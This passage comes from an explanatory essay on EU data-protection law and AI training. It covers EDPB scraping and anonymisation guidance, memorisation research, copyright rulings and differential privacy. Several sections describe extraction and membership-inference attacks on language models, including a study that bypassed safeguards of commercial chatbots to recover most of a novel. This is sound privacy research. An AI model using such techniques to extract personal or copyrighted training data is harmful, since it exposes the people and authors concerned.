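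A developer that fails the balancing test can add mitigating measures and weigh the interests again. The EDPB's suggestions include excluding intrusive sites, limiting the crawl to certain periods, deleting unnecessary data early, publishing the sources and letting people object before collection. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that developers who take such measures are significantly more likely to pass.

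The EDPB says that mitigating measures should not be confused with those the GDPR requires anyway, yet it lists the exclusion of certain sources as both a requirement of minimisation and a mitigating measure. A developer that keeps its crawler away from patient forums could reasonably ask whether this improves its position in the balancing test or merely avoids a separate breach. CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), an English version of its 2025 recommendations on scraping, makes the distinction clearer by putting mandatory measures and additional safeguards under separate headings. Inside Privacy's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on Legitimate Interest as a Legal Basis* adds that following the CNIL's list will ensure compliance with the accountability principle, an assurance the EDPB does not offer developers.

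Most frontier developers fall somewhere between its two worked examples of the balancing test. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no protective measures fails the test. A company that trains a text model generally passes if it has many safeguards and uses only freely accessible material that the people concerned have manifestly made public themselves. A developer that crawls the general web cannot meet that last condition, because its crawler cannot determine whether Anna or a moderator typed her entry.

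### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Legitimate interest does not lift Article 9's ban on processing special category data. The EDPB accepts that a developer will probably collect some of this data despite taking precautions, and that doing so is unlawful unless an exception applies. A strict reading could make almost any large crawl illegal.

To avoid that result, the EDPB turns to *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice on search engines. The Court held that search engines had no exemption from the ban, but that it applied to them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine had to check whether a result was lawful when the person concerned asked it to, not before it indexed the page. The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can cover AI training if four conditions hold:

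- The training has relevant similarities to the work of a search engine.
- The developer collects special category data only incidentally and never on purpose.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the material contains such data, and therefore to keep them out.
- The developer takes measures within its powers to prevent the data from spreading.

The measures go far beyond what the Court required of search engines. The developer must filter and exclude sites before collection, then delete any special category data immediately after collection or as soon as it identifies them. It must also do so when a person's request plausibly shows that the data fall under the ban. During development it must protect the model against extraction and add output filters, and after release it must keep monitoring what the model produces. The stricter approach makes sense because a search engine can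 remove a link at any time, whereas personal data, as the EDPB accepts, are hard to delete from a trained model.

Anna's forum would probably fail the second condition. A site for patients is bound to contain health data, so a developer that crawled it could hardly call her diagnosis incidental. The developer would have a much better case if a cycling club's newsletter mentioned that Anna had stopped racing because of multiple sclerosis, though it would still have to delete the sentence if she complained. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. A developer relying on the EDPB's test could not shift responsibility for its own copy to the website.

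The comparison with search engines is the weakest part of the argument. A search engine directs readers to a page that someone else publishes, while a developer copies the page and uses it to build a product. The EDPB insists on relevant similarities but does not say which ones count, and it stresses that the judgment does not create a general exemption. The third condition may also become harder to meet as language models get better and cheaper at recognising a diagnosis, because a developer will find it harder to claim that it could not have known what a page contained.

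### Answering for data the developer cannot list

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, praises the EDPB for admitting that developers may not know what they have collected, but objects that the EDPB's demands do not always reflect this. The criticism has some basis in the draft, where the EDPB writes that it is "not obvious" how a developer can meet the accountability principle for such a dataset, but still insists that it must. It seems hard for a company to prove that it holds only the data it needs if it cannot say whose data it has.

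One answer is for the developer to document its choices and test samples of the data instead of listing every person in it. Article 11 of the GDPR gives this some support, since a controller does not have to gather extra information to identify people merely to comply with the Regulation. A full inventory could also be dangerous, because a file of names and diagnoses drawn from the whole web would be far more useful to a blackmailer than the scattered pages. Minamoto and colleagues hesitate to release their classifier for a similar reason.

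Sampling works well for common kinds of data, as the phone-number example shows, but less well for rare ones. If staff read n random pages and find no diagnosis linked to a name, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of all pages contain one. For 100,000 pages that is 0.003%, which still allows up to 30,000 such pages in a corpus of 1 billion. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), which describes a search index for a large public web corpus, warns that samples cannot reliably capture how harmful content varies between languages. A developer can reduce this problem by sampling each language and type of site separately, but it then needs people or models that can judge the results in every language.

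The index also suggests that a developer's ignorance of who is in its corpus is partly a choice, since it can make the files searchable and look up anyone who asks. Documented criteria and good samples are a reasonable substitute for an inventory under the design duty, which concerns whether the measures work overall. But a low error rate doesn't help Anna if her line is among the errors, and only a search would find it. Sampling fits Article 9 worst, because that article protects each person's diagnosis and sets no acceptable error rate. Unless the courts accept the EDPB's reading of *GC and Others*, even a developer with excellent filters could be in breach for the few diagnoses they missed.

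## What a trained model retains and whether it counts as personal data

No filter catches every diagnosis and phone number, so the developer will train on some of them. Whether the GDPR applies to the finished weights depends mainly on how likely it is that someone can extract those details from them.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. During Meta's pause, Ireland's DPC requested an opinion on whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not always do so. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone can extract personal data in the training set directly from the model and that someone will obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.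 Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", but it applies the test to "any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough.

The EDPB rules out anonymity, without any testing, for a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice and for any model "designed to reply with personal data from the training" when someone asks about a specific person. A frontier assistant answers questions about public figures partly from what it learned in training, so on a literal reading no general-purpose assistant could be anonymous, whatever it had retained about Anna. The EDPB almost certainly did not mean to settle that question with one example, but it does not explain when answering questions about people becomes part of a model's design.

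For other models, the authority looks at the developer's evidence:

| Area | What the authority examines |
|---|---|
| Sources | Whether the selection criteria suited the purpose and excluded inappropriate sites |
| Data preparation | Whether the developer considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and how it filtered out irrelevant personal data |
| Training methods | Steps against overfitting, and privacy techniques such as differential privacy |
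| Outputs | Measures that make personal data less likely to appear in answers |
| Engineering checks | Code reviews and audits showing that the developer carried out the design as planned |
| Attack tests | The scope, frequency and quality of tests for membership inference, reproduction of training text and similar attacks |
| Documentation | Impact assessments, source addresses, the ratio of training data to parameters, test results and information given to deployers |

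None of this evidence is conclusive. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. An output filter can reduce what users obtain through queries, but it does nothing against someone with direct access to the weights, and the authority must also consider that kind of access. A model open to the public therefore needs tougher testing than one that only employees can use.

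The developer bears the burden of proof. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may find a breach of the accountability principle. The EDPB does not analyse Article 25 in the Opinion, though it calls data protection by design an "essential safeguard". The measures it lists still cover much of what the design duty covers, from the choice of websites to the training method.

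### Anonymous for whom

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had never told them it would share data with Deloitte.

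According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people concerned. But the duty to inform people depends on the controller's position when it collects the data, so the agency had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

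Applied to AI, the ruling means that a set of weights could be personal data for its developer and anonymous for the insurer that downloads it. The developer still has the corpus, so it can check whether a phone number that the model produces is Anna's. The insurer may be unable to tell. But by the same reasoning, a developer could not avoid the duties it has when collecting Anna's line by arguing that the weights would later be anonymous.

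The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) take up the ruling and limit what a developer can gain from it. If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in them, the data are personal for the sender too, and a developer that publishes its weights makes them available to everyone. The EDPB put the draft out for consultation together with its web-scraping guidelines, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026).

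The draft sets out three criteria. Data that meet all three are anonymous, and data that fail one need further analysis:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one individual.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same individual elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

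Weights contain no records to isolate, so No Inference matters most for a model. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if its use could affect that person's rights and interests, it relies on the data under test, and it could not have come from general knowledge or population statistics. A model that describes the usual symptoms of multiple sclerosis passes the test even if Anna has those symptoms, but a model that completes her phone number probably does not.

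The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion relies on someone's data by comparing the results produced with and without that person's records. For a model, this means training twice. Suppose a model trained on Anna's line completes "Anna Berg, 555" with "0142" in 20% of attempts, while a model trained on the same corpus without her line does so in 0.01%. Random guessing would also succeed 0.01% of the time, since four digits allow 10,000 combinations. The first model must therefore have learned the number from her line.

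No frontier developer can retrain its model once for every person in the corpus. It could withhold a random sample of contact details from training and compare how often the model completes those with how often it completes the ones it trained on. The difference would measure how much the model retained on average, but it would not rule out that the model had retained Anna's number. Where neither tracing nor comparison is possible, the EDPB lets the organisation show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.

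Other points in the draft also make anonymity harder to claim. The EDPB warns against arguing that nobody would be motivated to identify people. A legal ban on identifying them counts only if it works in practice, and a contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification easier, so data that are anonymous now may become personal later. An identification technique counts as successful even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset. A dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data counts as personal unless the organisation handles the parts separately, and nobody can separate Anna's part of the weights from the rest. One person's extractable phone number could therefore bring the whole model within the GDPR, although the EDPB does not draw that conclusion.

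The draft requires the result to be reliable. In one of its examples, a technique for inferring the salaries of a company's staff fails this requirement because it is right about only one employee and the person using it cannot tell which. A model that gave a thousand different phone numbers for Anna, one of them correct, would fail in a similar way, unless the person asking could check the numbers against the forum page or call them.

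### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extraction from memorisation, which people often confuse. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce specific training data in its output. Memorisation is broader and covers any training data that could be reconstructed by examining the model in any way. Successful extraction therefore proves memorisation, but a failed attempt does not rule it out. Membership inference only tests whether a given text was in the training corpus.

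In the standard test for extraction, a researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Since models usually choose their tokens at random according to the computed probabilities, a single attempt can mislead. Cooper and colleagues instead calculate the probability of the whole continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

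p(continuation) = p(token 51) × p(token 52) × … × p(token 100)

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Even if the model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers count a passage as extracted if the product is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model almost never reaches that level on a long passage it has not memorised.

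The same threshold would mean much less for a phone number. If the input already contains "555", a model that produces "0142" with 0.1% probability is only ten times better than a random guess, and would give about 999 wrong answers for each right one. A test of contact details needs its own threshold, based on the success rate of random guessing.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorised some of its training examples, including personal information. Subramani and colleagues report that this work linked memorisation to the size of the model and to how often a text appeared in the training data. Later studies found that extraction is also easier when the prompt includes more of the original text that precedes the target.

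These tendencies have exceptions. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that models hardly memorised the names in document headers, although these were among the most frequent tokens in the fine-tuning data. The headers were irrelevant to the task, and the models memorised them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. Extraction rates also differed between the seven languages tested. A developer that removed only repeated text, or tested only in English, could miss some of the personal data a model had memorised.

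### How much the weights can hold

A model can't memorise its whole corpus, because its weights have limited capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and therefore held 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. The team then calculated how many bits someone with the trained model would still need to write the sequence down:

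bits memorised = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model

If the trained model reduced a sequence from 704 bits to 100, it had memorised 604 bits. As the team added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number, in practice a weight).

Other estimates vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier research, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only 0.78 bits with random labels. These experiments used small models or artificial data, and none measured a frontier model.

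Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. If that capacity were spread evenly, Anna's entry of about twenty tokens would get 0.04 bits, while storing a random seven-digit phone number takes about 23 bits. On average, then, the model cannot keep anything close to a copy of its corpus.

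But models do not spread their capacity evenly. The same 28.8 billion bits could hold more than a billion seven-digit numbers if the model stored nothing else, and even the lowest estimate of capacity would leave room for about 270 million. Capacity limits how many people's data a model can memorise, but it doesn't rule out that the model has memorised Anna's. The ratio of data to parameters, which the EDPB wants developers to document, is therefore useful evidence of average risk but weak evidence for a test that covers every person.

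Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining. Companies often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on called an adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter can memorize about 2 bits per parameter for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and notes that the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold about 860,000 random phone numbers, more than enough to cover every customer of many companies.

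Capacity also affects membership inference. The simplest method uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. Morris and colleagues found that this difference shrinks as the corpus grows relative to the model, and derived a formula for the decline. They tested it on models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It was accurate at the extremes but less so in between, where one score was 0.66 instead of the predicted 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They expect that score for the average text in any model trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 per parameter.

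This result also concerns the average text and one simple method, in a corpus with no duplicates. Membership may matter less for Anna, because knowing that a general web corpus contained her entry reveals little that the forum page does not. It would matter far more if a clinic had fine-tuned a model on letters to its patients, because membership would then show that she was a patient there.

### Whole books from open and commercial models

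The strongest proof that weights can retain long passages comes from books. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have used for training. They tried to extract overlapping passages starting about every ten characters, some 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. The team recovered a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel.

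Commercial chat services add safeguards that published weights lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such services in August and September 2025. They counted only long, almost word-for-word matches. Their best single runs recovered the following shares of the same Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? |
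|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking, and developers have since released newer models. Most of the team's attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025 and found three months later that the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

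Both studies refute the claim that weights hold only general patterns of language, but they provide less evidence about whether a model retains Anna's entry. Many web pages quote, review and copy a famous novel, so a corpus may contain its sentences many times, while her entry appears once or twice.

### Names, email addresses and phone numbers

Studies of contact details give lower rates and disagree about what the rates mean. Subramani and colleagues took 483 hand-checked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile, a public corpus. They then prompted Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of the items exactly, compared with 2.7% for the smallest.

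Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, ran a similar test in 32 languages on models trained on mC4, a multilingual web corpus. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted the model GPT-J without any names or addresses and compared the email addresses in its replies with a collection of emails from the energy company Enron that was part of its training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two small diffusion models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right.

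| Study | Model | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 42 of 214 (19.6%) | 6 of 142 (4.2%) |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT, 13 billion parameters | 527 of about 49,000 (1.08%) | 118 of about 51,000 (0.23%) |
| *On the Privacy of LLMs* | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 374 different addresses in 5,000 replies | Not reported |
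| *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* | Diffusion models, 170 and 629 million parameters | Very few | None |

Phone numbers were much harder to recover than email addresses in the two studies that measured rates for both, perhaps because digits follow no pattern that a model can use. The 4.2% for Pythia is a rough figure because only six phone numbers were recovered. In that study, larger models recovered more email addresses but not consistently more phone numbers. They also reproduced area codes, which can reveal roughly where someone lives, about five times as often as full numbers.

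Luo and colleagues argue that even these figures exaggerate memorisation. If the preceding text contains "Anna Berg" and the name of her employer, a model can guess an address like anna.berg@ followed by the company's domain without ever having seen it. To control for this, they measured how much of each address or number already appeared in the preceding text:

overlap = length of the longest shared string ÷ length of the address or number

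The overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses that the largest model recovered and 0.50 for those it did not. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or another extension that differed by only one or two digits. In cases with an overlap below 0.5, the recovery rate for email addresses was almost zero. Given only a person's name and similar details, the largest model produced the right phone number in fewer than one case in 10,000.

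Under the draft guidelines, producing an address that anyone could guess from a name and a common format does not show that a model's weights contain personal data. A developer that reported a raw extraction rate, without excluding such guesses, could overstate its legal problem.

The GPT-J result is harder to attribute to guessing, because the input contained no names to guess from. Some of the 374 addresses may still match the corpus by chance, by combining a common name with the Enron format, but it is unlikely that all of them do. The finding by Luo and colleagues also depends on models that may have seen each address only once. A high overlap does not prove that the model guessed, since familiar text can also help it recall something it has memorised.

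The studies suggest that a model is unlikely to output the phone number of someone who appears once in its corpus, and that some people are much more exposed than others. The models studied are all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models tend to memorise more, while better deduplication should reduce memorisation. Outsiders can't work out the net effect for a current frontier model, because they would need its corpus to check what it had reproduced.

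### Whether weights store personal data

Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that some models could count as personal data. They relied on early attacks that inferred who was in a training set or reconstructed facts about those people, which showed that training does not always destroy the information in the data. Their claim covered only models vulnerable to such attacks, not every model trained on personal data.

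The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), published five months before the EDPB's Opinion, took the opposite view, that language models store no personal data. Its main argument is that a model handles text as tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about anyone. Training then records how likely one fragment is to follow another, which the Commissioner regards as a fact about language. The Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses as personal data, but their function is to identify a particular car or device and so a person. In the Commissioner's view, nothing in the weights has that function. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

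This argument would also imply that text files and tokenized corpora contain no personal data, yet both plainly do. A text file consists of characters that mean nothing individually, and a tokenized corpus consists of the same fragments as Mia Müller's name. The test is whether someone can recover the fragments in the right order. The EDPB takes this approach, and holds that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. The Commissioner answers a related comparison with encryption by pointing out that no key restores all the training data. That is true, but Anna's case requires only that one line be recoverable.

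A better argument from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information is that, even if attacks can recover personal data, they require expertise, time and money, and may be illegal in Germany. An attacker also needs the training data to tell a real phone number from an invented one. Under the case law, means of identifying someone that are illegal or take disproportionate effort do not normally count when deciding whether data is personal.

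This was a reasonable position in July 2024, but later evidence has weakened it. Two of the four commercial services reproduced most of a novel without anyone bypassing a safeguard. Under the draft guidelines, a legal ban no longer counts if there is evidence that people ignore it. Anna's number can be checked on the forum while it is still online, without the whole corpus. The effort argument still holds for people whose details a model would reveal only after thousands of attempts, if nobody could verify those details.

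Other German authorities disagree with Hamburg. Baden-Württemberg's authority considers that the numbers in an AI system may identify a person, and that providers must assess whether others can obtain personal data from it, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. When the federal commissioner opened a consultation, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025). The EDPB's case-by-case approach fits the measurements best because they vary so widely between models, texts and people, but it leaves developers unable to know in advance how an authority will classify their models.

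### Two copyright courts on the same question

In November 2025 two courts reached opposite results on whether model weights contain copies of copyrighted works. One, in Munich, ruled for GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany and had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. Ahmed and colleagues summarise the ruling as finding that both the lyrics in the outputs and the lyrics memorised in the model can be infringing copies. The decision was under appeal in January 2026.

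The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself, a claim that raised the problem of where the training took place. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" because making it had involved copying photographs. The High Court rejected this argument because the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs.

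The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court inferred that the model contained the lyrics because users could obtain them with simple prompts. Getty's argument did not depend on showing that particular photographs were still in the weights. A London court might decide differently if a model could reproduce a whole novel, and a Munich court would have less evidence if a model reproduced nothing.

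Munich's reasoning supports the EDPB against Hamburg on one point, because it accepts that a work can exist in the weights as probabilities. But copyright and data protection law have different tests. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, so a model could reveal Anna's diagnosis in new words without copying anything. Cooper and colleagues note that a memorised copy may matter in copyright law even if nobody has a practical way to extract it. Under the GDPR, whether information is personal data depends partly on the effort needed to reach it, so the same weights could contain an infringing copy of a song and still be anonymous.

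### How the classification affects design work

If a developer can show that its model's weights are anonymous, its GDPR duties for those weights end with training. The EDPB accepts that the GDPR would then not apply to running the model, and that even unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. The GDPR would still cover the corpus, the training and any personal data that users type in. But Article 25's design duty would no longer cover the weights, and a person whose data was used in training would have no GDPR claim over them.

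In principle, this rewards good design, because a developer that filters its corpus, removes repeated text and uses training methods that limit memorisation could avoid a large set of obligations. The incentive works only if careful developers are able to avoid those obligations and careless developers do not avoid them too.

The position of the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information fails the first condition. If no language model stores personal data, a developer has no duties over its model's weights, whether it masks every phone number or none. The Commissioner does insist that training must comply with the GDPR and that people have rights over a system's outputs, and it advises organisations that run models to guard against extraction. But it also holds that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the model, which removes much of a buyer's reason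 to ask how the developer made it.

A strict reading of the EDPB's test fails the second condition. Suppose a developer tests 100,000 phone numbers from its corpus and the model gives out 50. After better filtering and deduplication, it trains a new model that gives out five. The risk has fallen by 90%, but on the strict reading both models contain personal data, so the developer's legal position has not changed. Even if a model gave out none of the tested numbers, that would not prove it contains no personal data. By the 3/n rule for random samples, that result is consistent with up to 1,500 disclosures in a corpus with 50 million phone numbers.

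The strict test may also discourage developers from testing their models, because a thorough search for memorised phone numbers may find evidence that the model is personal data. The EDPB reduces this problem by making developers prove anonymity, so a lack of tests counts against the developer. This works only if the developer claims anonymity. A developer that expects to fail the test can instead accept that the weights are personal data and skip the search, unless another rule requires it.

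Article 25 can supply that rule, because its demand for effective measures applies during training, whether or not the resulting weights count as personal data. An authority could ask how often the model reproduces contact details from its training data, compared with details withheld from training. It could then treat a fall from 50 reproduced details to five as an improvement, without first deciding whether the remaining five make the weights personal data.

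The classification would still matter after release, especially for published weights. Under the draft guidelines, anonymous data become personal again if new techniques make identification likely enough. A developer that runs the model as its own service can respond by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but one that has published the weights cannot recall downloaded copies. An insurer running one of those copies might become responsible for personal data that nobody could extract when it chose the model.

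## Training methods that limit what a model memorises

If Anna's line gets through every filter, the developer can still limit how much the training program learns from it. Some training methods apply this limit to every passage in the corpus, so nobody has to find her name first. Differential privacy is the strongest of these methods, but it is expensive, so whether Article 25 can require it depends heavily on how an authority weighs cost.

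### What differential privacy promises

Suppose a developer trains a model on a corpus D and then starts again with a corpus D′ that differs only in one unit, for example one passage. Training is partly random, so each corpus could produce many different models. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of corpora and every set O of possible results,

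Pr[A(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in O] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one unit of training data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. If ε and δ were both zero, no unit could affect the result and the model would learn nothing from the data.

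In the anonymity example, training on Anna's line raised the chance of completing her phone number from 0.01% to 20%. At ε = 2, her line could multiply the original 0.01% by at most e^ε, or about 7.4, which would raise it to 0.074%. This limit ignores δ and applies to the chance averaged over the possible training runs.

The same ceiling applies to inferring whether the corpus contained a certain text. Someone who starts with even odds that it did can raise them to at most 7.4 to 1 by studying the model, which is a probability of about 88%. Real attacks may achieve much less than this worst case. Later steps cannot weaken the guarantee if they make no further use of the protected data, a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls post-processing invariance. The guarantee therefore holds against clever prompts and direct inspection of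 the weights.

Differential privacy thus limits in advance the difference that the EDPB's with-and-without comparison would measure for every unit, and the developer has to train the model only once.

### How private gradient descent works

The usual private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes ordinary training so that no single example can move the weights far:

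1. The program draws a random batch, in which each example has the same small chance of appearing.
2. For each example separately, it computes the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the rate of change of the loss for every weight.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a fixed limit, the program scales it down to that limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
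4. It adds the clipped gradients together.
5. It adds random noise to every number in the sum.
6. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.
7. Software called a privacy accountant calculates how much of the budget the training has used, from the amount of noise, the chance of selection and the number of steps.

Google used this method for VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the average batch held about 518,000 sequences of text, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit. With a limit of 1, Anna's sequence could contribute at most 1/518,000, or about 0.0000019, to the average gradient. The noise in each number of that gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.0000012, so her largest possible effect is close in size to the noise. Private training needs very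 large batches so that a grammatical pattern, which pushes hundreds of thousands of gradients the same way, stands out clearly from that noise.

Selecting the sequences for each batch at random provides much of the protection. By the report's figures, a given sequence would appear in about four of the 100,000 batches, and an attacker does not know which ones.

### Whether the protected unit is a person

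The developer chooses the unit of data to which the definition applies. VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If Anna appears in five sequences, removing her from the corpus means removing five units, and each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to e². The five removals together can change it by up to (e²)⁵ = e¹⁰, so the bound for her as a person is ε = 10. The table again ignores δ and assumes a 0.01% chance of guessing her number.

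| Sequences that contain Anna's number | ε for Anna | Highest odds from an even start | Highest chance of completing her number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.074% |
| 3 | 6 | About 400 to 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 10 | About 22,000 to 1 | No limit |
| 7 | 14 | About 1.2 million to 1 | No limit |

With five sequences, the calculated upper limit on the probability that the model completes her number exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out, even though the model may have memorised nothing about her.

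A single web page can be enough to reach the last row, because Google sampled some documents up to seven times, though it sampled most sources fewer than three times, and its guarantee treats the repeated sequences as separate units. A long document can also span several sequences. In Google's blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They recommend protecting whole users where data clearly belong to particular users.

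The GDPR protects an identifiable person, however many sequences mention her. To give Anna a differential privacy guarantee that covers all of those sequences, a developer would have to find every passage about her in the corpus, including those that call her only "our treasurer". That search would create the dangerous inventory of names that documented sampling was supposed to make unnecessary. Guarantees for individual users are easier to provide when the data come from user accounts, because the account shows who supplied each text. But such a guarantee covers the user who supplied the text, not the people mentioned in it. If ten friends write about Anna's illness, the ε in her bound is ten times the ε in each friend's.

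### What the guarantee costs

Google compared VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
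| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training does not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since Gemma 3 also had a newer architecture and training recipe. Google detected no memorisation when it ran the standard extraction test on VaultGemma with about a million training samples, while every ordinary Gemma model it tested had memorised some passages. But a test for 50-token passages would not show that a model had learned only the last four digits of Anna's number.

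Private training can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of claims from the privately trained VaultGemma, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it predates the Wikipedia articles. The automatic checker's results often differed from those of human annotators, but in a separate test of fine-tuned models, the annotators also found more unsupported claims after private training.

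In another experiment, the team taught GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned nothing even at that frequency. This is the desired result for Anna's phone number, but the method would also keep the model from learning a little-known scientific finding. A model that never learned Anna's diagnosis may also invent one, which would raise a problem under the GDPR's accuracy principle. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training to express doubt or refuse would reduce these errors.

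The method also uses a great deal of computation. VaultGemma's training batches total about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, while a common rule for ordinary models is 20 per parameter. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a model with about 50 billion parameters at the ordinary ratio.

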